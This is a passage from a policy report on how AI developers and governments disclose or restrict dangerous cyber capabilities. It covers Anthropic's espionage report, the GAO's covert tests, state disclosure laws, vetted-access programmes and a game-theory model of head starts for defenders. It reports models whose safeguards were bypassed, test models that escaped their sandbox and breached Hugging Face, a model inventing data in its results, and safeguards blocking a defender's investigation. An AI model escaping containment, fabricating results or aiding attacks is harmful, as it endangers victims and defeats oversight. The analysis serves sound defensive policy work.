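Export controls have broad exceptions for research. The EU controls do not apply to software or technical knowledge in the public domain, meaning that anyone can have it and pass it on without restriction. They also exempt technical knowledge that counts as basic scientific research or that people share to report software flaws or respond to attacks. American export rules similarly exclude most published information and fundamental research.

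Because of these exceptions, researchers who restrict access for safety reasons may face more legal work than those who publish everything. A pipeline that a university publishes for everyone would generally fall under the public-domain exception. If the university instead sends it to a few foreign researchers who agree not to pass it on, that exception no longer applies, and the university may need a licence or another exception.

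The EU AI Act places few limits on this kind of research. It exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, though not testing in real-world conditions. Other laws, including those against breaking into computers, still apply.

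The Act regulates AI systems and models, not academic papers, and malware that contains no AI is not an AI system just because a model wrote it. A university that published a research agent's code for free, purely for research, would probably keep the research exemption, but a company that turned the same agent into a commercial security-testing product would lose it.

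## What should AI developers and governments disclose about their own tests and misuse cases?

AI developers should usually publish the traces that attackers leave, their models' level of ability and a clear account of how they tested it. They should hold back instructions and working programs that an attacker could reuse. They have sometimes described in some detail how attackers used a model without telling defenders how to recognise the attack. California now requires large developers to publish some information about their tests, and New York will do so from January 2027, but neither law would have forced companies to publish most of the misuse cases known so far.

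### Who needs which information

Defenders first need indicators of compromise, such as the tools and computers that an attacker used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) explains that if investigators publish these, other organisations can search their own records for them and find out whether they were victims of the same campaign. Defenders also need to know how the attacker behaves, because a group like GTG-20006 can rebuild a tool until it no longer matches the published indicators.

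Policymakers mostly need to know what models can do and how quickly this is changing. A minister deciding whether hospitals need more money for security doesn't need the address of an attacker's server. Governments depend heavily on companies for information about capabilities. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted from new AI capabilities. Anthropic caught one espionage campaign only because the attackers were using its service.

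Outside researchers need enough detail about how a test was run to check its results. If a developer reports that its model failed to produce complex malware, researchers need to know how many attempts the model made. Five failures are weak evidence that the model can't produce such malware, because a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Researchers also need to know which tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on and what counted as success.

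Attackers gain most from operational detail, such as working code or the exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards. Much of what other readers need is of little use to attackers. The number of attempts in a test doesn't help anyone write malware, and the address of a server that one group has already used doesn't help other criminals. Publishing the address does warn that group that investigators have found its server, so a short delay can be sensible. Deciding whether to publish the exact prompts in a test is harder, because they would help researchers repeat it but might also help attackers.

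### What system cards report about malicious code

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The thresholds used in these tests come from the developer's safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum published a report in February 2026 listing its members' thresholds as of January, along with some of the public tests cited in their system cards and technical reports. The table covers the three companies whose misuse reports are best known.

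| Company | Ability that counts as crossing a threshold | Public tests cited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by developing complex malware | Cybench, CyberGym, SWE-bench Verified |
| OpenAI | High: automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | CVE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified |
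| Google DeepMind | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale | SWE-bench Verified |

Only Anthropic's threshold mentions malware. The only test all three companies cite, SWE-bench Verified, measures how well a model fixes ordinary software bugs. Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and CyberGym and CVE-Bench concern flaws in software. None of the four measures whether a model can write working malware, so readers can't use them to compare the companies' models on this ability.

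The Forum's list is incomplete, and developers also run tests of their own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's for GPT-5-Codex, both from 2025, report how often the models refused requests for malicious code. Google's 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro concentrated on hacking challenges. Those models are now outdated, but the difference in approach still matters because refusal rates measure whether a model will help, while hacking challenges measure whether it can break in. Comparing the companies' results therefore reveals little about which model is more dangerous. The companies also don't publish their full sets of requests, so outsiders can't tell how many were for working code and how many were for explanations.

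### How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

According to the Frontier Model Forum, no single test settles the matter. Developers combine several kinds of evidence, including hacking challenges, simulated networks, probing by security experts and trials with human participants. They often test a model before adding safeguards, to find the most it can do, again afterwards, and once more close to release. The Forum suggests looking at five abilities together:

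- planning an attack;
- finding a previously unknown flaw;
- developing complex malware;
- gaining further access inside a system;
- attacking a well-protected target without a person's help.

It recommends asking whether the model does each of these significantly better than other available resources. A system card that reported this comparison, which tests for uplift, would be much more informative than one that gave only the model's score.

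The Forum acknowledges several weaknesses in current tests. Developers give their models different tools and instructions, so their results are hard to compare. A model may have seen the answers to a public challenge during training. Once models score close to the maximum, a test can no longer detect improvement. Nobody has settled what combination of evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold, so two developers could reach different decisions from the same results.

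The Forum also acknowledges that most thresholds concern help for people with little skill, and that the frameworks generally don't cover what highly skilled, well-funded groups could do with a model. This is a serious omission, because the most worrying malware case so far involved a state espionage group that was already skilled. A developer could truthfully report in a card that a model gives novices little help, while the same model lets such a group rebuild its malware automatically. Developers should therefore report uplift separately for novices and experts, and measure the experts' speed as well as whether they succeed.

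### The espionage report that contained no indicators

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described how a group that the company called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic explained how the attackers divided the work between agents, which steps a person had to approve and roughly how long the approvals took. It gave no file fingerprints, server addresses or other indicators, and did not name the public hacking tools that the agents used.

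Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper, wrote on LinkedIn the next day that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, made the same criticism in his own article, writing that without indicators, defenders could not tell whether they too had been victims. He contrasted the report with one that the US cyber security agency CISA and its foreign partners had recently published on Chinese espionage, which included detailed indicators.

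The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that readers could verify very little of Anthropic's report and that it did not explain how a response team would identify an AI agent on its network. The article also mentions a report from the previous month by the security firm Volexity, which concluded that another group probably used language models and also published indicators for defenders to search for. So a firm can report on attackers' use of AI and still help defenders look for them.

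Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had chosen not to release them publicly. Anthropic had also notified affected organisations and the authorities.

Private sharing was a reasonable first step, because a large security firm can use an indicator to protect all its customers. But it doesn't help an organisation if neither it nor its security supplier has a sharing agreement. Anthropic could notify only the victims it knew about, and it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. If they had used the same servers against other targets without Claude, public indicators might have been the only way for those victims to find out.

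Beaumont also complained that the attackers relied on off-the-shelf methods that security products could already detect, which slightly weakens this argument. If he is right, fingerprints of their tools would have added little, and the most useful indicators would have been the addresses they connected from.

### Should Anthropic have published the prompts?

Some critics wanted much more than indicators. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but asked for specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures, so that defenders could learn from them. *Views on AI & the Anthropic Report* (2026), a blog post by an experienced investigator of break-ins, argues that the prompts would tell defenders little, because nothing in Anthropic's report suggested that the agents used different methods from a human attacker, only that they worked faster. It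 adds that the prompts might show attackers what once worked with Claude.

The blogger is probably right about the prompts, because defenders see the activity on their network but not the conversation that caused it. But Easterly also asked how often people had to intervene and how reliable the agents' results were. Companies can publish figures like these without helping attackers much.

The report's most quoted figure is Anthropic's estimate, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests, that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so by time alone the person did between about 1% and 14% of the work. However, Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, which people did. Including that labour would raise the human share, perhaps by a lot.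 Policymakers who don't know what Anthropic counted could easily underestimate how much human skill the campaign needed.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. This was an important disclosure, and it made the attack look less impressive. It would have been even more useful with a figure for how often this happened.

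### What changed in September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses part of the criticism. It lists indicators for several attackers, including GTG-20006. For a group of data thieves, the indicators cover where they sent stolen data, their Telegram groups and the internet addresses they attacked from. The report also names seven pieces of malware that GTG-20006 used, so analysts can connect Anthropic's findings with what other firms have seen.

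The coverage is uneven. The account of GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, describes its automated research on software flaws at length but has no indicators section. The group's hands-on break-ins targeted victims in China, so Anthropic may have thought few of its readers would find traces of them.

Indicators also lose value with time. The report covers activity from as early as December 2025, and an attacker can abandon a server within days. Old addresses can still help a victim discover a past break-in if it still has records from that time, but they are less useful for stopping the next attack, especially one by a group like GTG-20006 that uses disposable servers.

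The new indicators do not settle the dispute about how much work AI did. A company that finds GTG-20006's malware on its computers can confirm that the group attacked it, but not that an AI agent rebuilt the malware. SC Media noted during the 2025 dispute that reports of major incidents often include third-party confirmation as well as indicators, and that getting it takes time. To check evidence that only an AI company holds, an independent investigator would have to inspect the company's records under a confidentiality agreement.

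Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts and published anonymised totals for each attack technique in an interactive tool. They said that Anthropic continues to share technical indicators with partners in government and industry. The totals show policymakers what attackers want from a model without helping anyone repeat an attack, but they cannot help a defender recognise a particular attacker.

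### How the GAO published its covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, offers a useful model for publishing dangerous test results. In spring 2026, its staff covertly tested whether four widely used AI platforms would help someone plan a physical attack. Although the tests were not about malware, the GAO also had to show that a danger existed without making it worse.

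GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the four platforms as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, but presents the results under randomly assigned letters, A to D. It reports that each platform gave usable information, that each platform's safeguards responded, and that the testers got past them. The GAO checked the information through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The report recreates one platform's attack timeline, with parts of the timeline removed so that readers can see what sort of answer the model gave without getting a plan. It also includes the companies' comments.

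ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. All four told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. The GAO's report is dated 16 October, but the GAO says it did not publish it until 18 November, so the companies had several months between the tests and publication to make changes.

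The letters keep attackers from learning which platform is easiest to misuse. They also discourage readers from ranking the platforms, which the evidence could not support because the GAO tested each platform only once, on one of two scenarios. The overall result, four successes in four attempts, is also less certain than it may seem. If such attempts succeeded only 47% of the time, all four would still succeed in about one of every 20 repetitions of the study.

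Readers lost little from the anonymity because all four platforms failed. If only one had failed, customers and regulators would have had good reason to know which. In that case, the GAO could have told regulators the name privately and published it after the company fixed the problem.

Researchers could report a malware test in much the same way. They could publish how many models produced working programs, give each developer its own results, and print a harmless excerpt from one answer. The delay would help less if the test included open-weight models, which developers can't fix after release.

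Other American government tests have been less open. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make leading AI systems misbehave. NIST, the US standards agency, ran the programme behind the exercise but never officially published the results. The GAO's report shows that an agency can remove the dangerous details and publish the rest.

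In June 2026 the White House began developing a voluntary programme to test companies' most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reported that the administration had not published full details of how it would evaluate the models. The government could publish the abilities it tests for, the standard for passing and the overall results, while keeping test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass them.

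### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of such risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. California therefore now requires parts of a system card, but the summary need not include enough detail for anyone to check the tests.

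Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules rightly let developers withhold working malware. The exception for trade secrets is more worrying, because a company could use it to hide how it ran a test. Requiring a reason at least helps readers tell commercial redactions from those made for safety.

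Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are not public, but the office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

Few known malware cases would qualify. Apart from incidents in which someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, the law mainly concerns catastrophic harm, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. GTG-20006 stole a lot of data, but people directed its campaign, and nothing suggests that it killed anyone. Companies report such cases voluntarily, and neither state requires developers to publish indicators of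 compromise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue limit as in California will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. As in California, they may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and public safety.

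New York's shorter deadline warns officials sooner, but the first report will often be incomplete. Anthropic took ten days to determine the full extent of GTG-1002's campaign. If a similar case were serious enough to fall under both laws, a developer could finish its investigation before California's deadline but would have to tell New York what it knew within three days and correct the details later. The shorter deadline is probably better for an attack still in progress, as long as officials treat early reports as provisional.

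### Announcing a discovery without publishing it

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and messages secret, but did not publish the details. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

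On 5 December the companies released their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They had already told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

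Announcing only that a result exists warns policymakers and keeps the method from most attackers. But rival laboratories and foreign intelligence agencies, the groups best able to repeat the search, also learn that it is worthwhile. Outside cryptographers can't check the assurance that the public is safe, and engineers who maintain bank or hospital systems can't tell whether they need to change anything.

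Restricting the details of an encryption weakness is easier to defend than restricting those of a malware-generation pipeline, because the restriction can end once engineers replace the weak method, although replacing one that is in use everywhere can take years. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy protects the public only until someone else finds the same weaknesses, and the engineers who have to replace the affected methods need to know which ones they are before then.

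## Can restricted access replace the choice between publication and secrecy?

Restricted access can give defenders much of the benefit of publication without giving everyone a copy, but only until attackers can get something equally good elsewhere. AI companies now offer their strongest hacking abilities to vetted users. These users have found a great many software flaws, but they fix them much more slowly than they find them. Restricted access could also work for a malware-generation pipeline if its makers ran it for other people instead of handing it over.

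### How structured access works

Under structured access, a provider lets people use a dangerous capability through a service it controls, and it checks who they are and monitors what they do. Happe and colleagues associate the idea with Shevlane, who also co-wrote the framework for weighing publication decisions.

Structured access is a middle option between publishing a tool, which gives everyone a permanent copy, and withholding it entirely. Users get the tool's results but not the tool itself, so the provider can refuse a request, close an account or change the rules later. Gated release is weaker, because the provider checks people once and then gives them a copy it can't monitor or take back.

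Providers can also restrict some requests without refusing them. *Navigating Dual-Use*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes several ways to do this, such as answering but monitoring the user, or asking for proof of identity first. Irregular suggests identity checks mainly for expert techniques, because basic knowledge is easy to find elsewhere and most people who need expert techniques work for organisations that can prove who they are.

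Irregular warns that any policy will refuse some honest users and admit some attackers. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 of them are attackers. A check that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest users would admit two attackers and turn away 49 honest users.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it considered its new model, Mythos Preview, too good at exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive work, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. The first participants included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Those that joined in June included power, water, health care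 and communications companies.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. By July they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Only some partners answered the survey behind that count, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer.

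Repairs have been much slower. By 22 May, maintainers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. So the main shortage was of people to make repairs, and giving more organisations a better flaw-finding model doesn't solve that.

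Outsiders have trouble checking the results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. Anthropic replies that details would endanger users who haven't yet installed the fixes, which is the usual reason for coordinated disclosure. That reply doesn't cover flaws that maintainers have already fixed. The security firm VulnCheck found that the entries in Anthropic's public list did not add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed.

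The number of flaws found also doesn't show how many attacks the project prevented. A VulnCheck researcher found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. The fixes may have arrived in time to prevent attacks, or attackers may never have had a use for most of these flaws. Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and began offering open-source projects free scans.

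### The vetted-user programmes

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Security professionals can apply for weaker safeguards, and since October 2026 the company has offered three levels of access. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
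|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

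Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for Red Team Access need background checks on staff and evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or earlier test reports. Anthropic keeps records of use by default to check for misuse. It bans extortion and mass destruction of data at every level of access, and can withdraw access at any time.

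The Hacker News reports a test of 50 tasks in which the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with Defense Access, and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. Protection at that level therefore depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring users.

Anthropic also offers a more restrictive arrangement, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Products run the model in the background and return only a particular result, such as a suggested fix or a security alert. The customer can't ask the model for anything else, so Anthropic considers the risk much lower than with direct access.

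OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership scheme for organisations. In April it added higher levels of access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The highest level included GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused security work less often and could examine compiled programs for malware without their source code. OpenAI named participants including US Bank and SpecterOps, a security-testing company that usually publishes its own attack tools. It also let American and British government institutes test the model's abilities and safeguards.

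Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's early decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders but gives attackers more chances to gain access. Anthropic has since moved closer to it by admitting individuals.

### When safeguards block defenders

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then said that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and caused the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

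Hugging Face wanted to use commercial models to analyse its records of the attack, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

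Defense Access now covers this kind of work, so vetting is a partial answer. But the attack on Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and even a two-day approval could come too late, so companies would have to apply before they needed help. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still get some refusals.

By running GLM-5.2 on its own computers, Hugging Face also avoided sending stolen credentials to another company. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store their data in cloud systems they control, but for now its programme normally requires them to let Anthropic keep records. Defenders may therefore want an open-weight model ready even if they have approved access to a stronger one.

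Vetting customers also can't prevent harm from a developer's own tests, which caused the breach. At least one of the models involved was unreleased.

### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

A company that controls access to the best defensive tools can exclude people unfairly or for commercial reasons. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone would pass the capability on, the laws where the applicant operates, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns, but the company judges them itself.

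Governments also have influence over who gets access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so American officials may affect who can use these models to test another country's power grid. Happe and colleagues note that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. They also describe a market dominated by the United States and China, and worry about how well it serves Europe and the Global South.

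Somebody has to decide who gets access, since admitting everyone amounts to publication. Anthropic publishes its requirements and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and an organisation that one company refuses can apply to another. An appeal to someone outside the company would be a further safeguard. Happe and colleagues mention an international body modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog, but they think current politics favours an arms race.

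### Who gets left out?

Vetting favours organisations with staff, money and paperwork. Anthropic's programme requires a paid plan. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers. A capable self-taught researcher in a country with few certified professionals may fail these checks, while a well-funded criminal might be able to buy a company that passes them.

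Glasswing reached more than 15 countries when it expanded in June, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), but most of the world is still left out. Anthropic said it would prioritize essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers in later expansions.

But people can benefit without being members. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and everyone who installs the new version gets the fixes. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These measures do less for a hospital that runs old equipment that nobody writes fixes for any more. It needs money and technicians more than access to a model.

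### What open-weight models leave for restriction to do

Restricting access to a model protects people only from what it can do beyond the models anyone can download. Attackers can download GLM-5.2, which was good enough for Hugging Face's investigation. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon.

Restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to make lasting repairs. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use game theory to work out how long such a head start should last. Their July 2026 model has three players: an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first and chooses one of three policies:

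- public release, which gives both sides the new AI model at once;
- pre-release, which gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker after a set number of weeks;
- embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous AI model.

The defender and attacker then race over the same software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and release it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or work backwards from the released fix. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises the chance that the step succeeds. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed amount for each week of delay.

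If a step has probability *p* of succeeding each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The table applies this to Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor in the study, Mythos Preview. The table covers a single flaw and leaves out attacks based on a released fix.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender releases a fix | Attacker has a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
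| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If the attacker and defender both get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender gets it, the defender moves ahead. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' models, not on how good the models are. With two flaws, the best head start for defenders using Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than under public release. For each of the four model upgrades they studied, giving defenders early access for some period was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations.

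The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The attacker is completely shut out.** During the head start, nobody steals access and no rival or open-weight model catches up. Real attackers have used stolen access keys, as the French-speaking activist did.
- **Delay has a moderate cost.** Nobody could measure this cost, so the researchers chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. A high enough cost would favour immediate release.
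- **The estimates are roughly right.** They come from five simulated experts, all played by the same language model. The 80% to 95% reflects disagreement among those experts, but they could all be wrong in the same way.
- **One defender represents everyone.** This defender has the new model at once and faces at most three flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than 100,000, and most defenders were not partners.

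The model also leaves out release with safeguards, which Anthropic chose for Fable, and it covers repairing software flaws but not detecting malware. A fix still works after the head start ends, but attackers who get the AI model later can use it to change their malware until it avoids the new detections. The argument for a head start is therefore stronger for software repairs than for malware detection.

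### Could researchers share malware pipelines this way?

Some researchers already give malware samples only to approved applicants, who keep their own copies. Structured access would instead keep the material on a host's computers. A security company could submit its product, and the host would run the pipeline against it and return the results and the samples the product missed. A researcher who doubted a published success rate could ask the host to repeat the experiment under different conditions. A researcher who wanted to test a detection program on a dataset could submit the program and receive only its scores.

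This would make published results easier to check without giving anyone the generator. It would be less useful to people who need to study the pipeline's code, and the host would have to run dangerous programs safely for years.

Researchers are poorly placed to check people who apply for access to their work. They seldom have the staff to verify identities, and they might be tempted to turn away critics. A consortium of universities or a national cyber security agency could check each person once for many projects and deal with any export licences. An agency would have more expertise, but foreign researchers might not trust it, or it might not admit them. Either body should publish its criteria and let someone else hear appeals. It could check independent researchers by their identity and previous work, so they would not need an employer to vouch for them.

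Checking applications would probably cost less than providing secure computers and people to run the tests. If the host received 200 applications a year and spent three hours on each, checking would take 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. The computers and staff would still cost money after a research grant ended. Research funders could pay for the basic service and large security companies could pay for their own tests, with free access for universities and small organisations. Companies that pay should have no say in who else is admitted.

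The host also needs a plan for leaks. If 100 people hold copies of the pipeline and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. With ten people it is about 10%. The host can't recall a stolen copy. Running the pipeline as a service has the advantage that the host can cancel a stolen password.

If a pipeline leaked, the host should immediately warn security firms and give them samples to build detections from. It should also tell the developer of the underlying model, if the developer can still change the model's safeguards. The host would then have to reconsider the restrictions, because they might now exclude more defenders than attackers. It need not publish everything at once, since a pipeline that one criminal group has is still less dangerous than one that every criminal can download.
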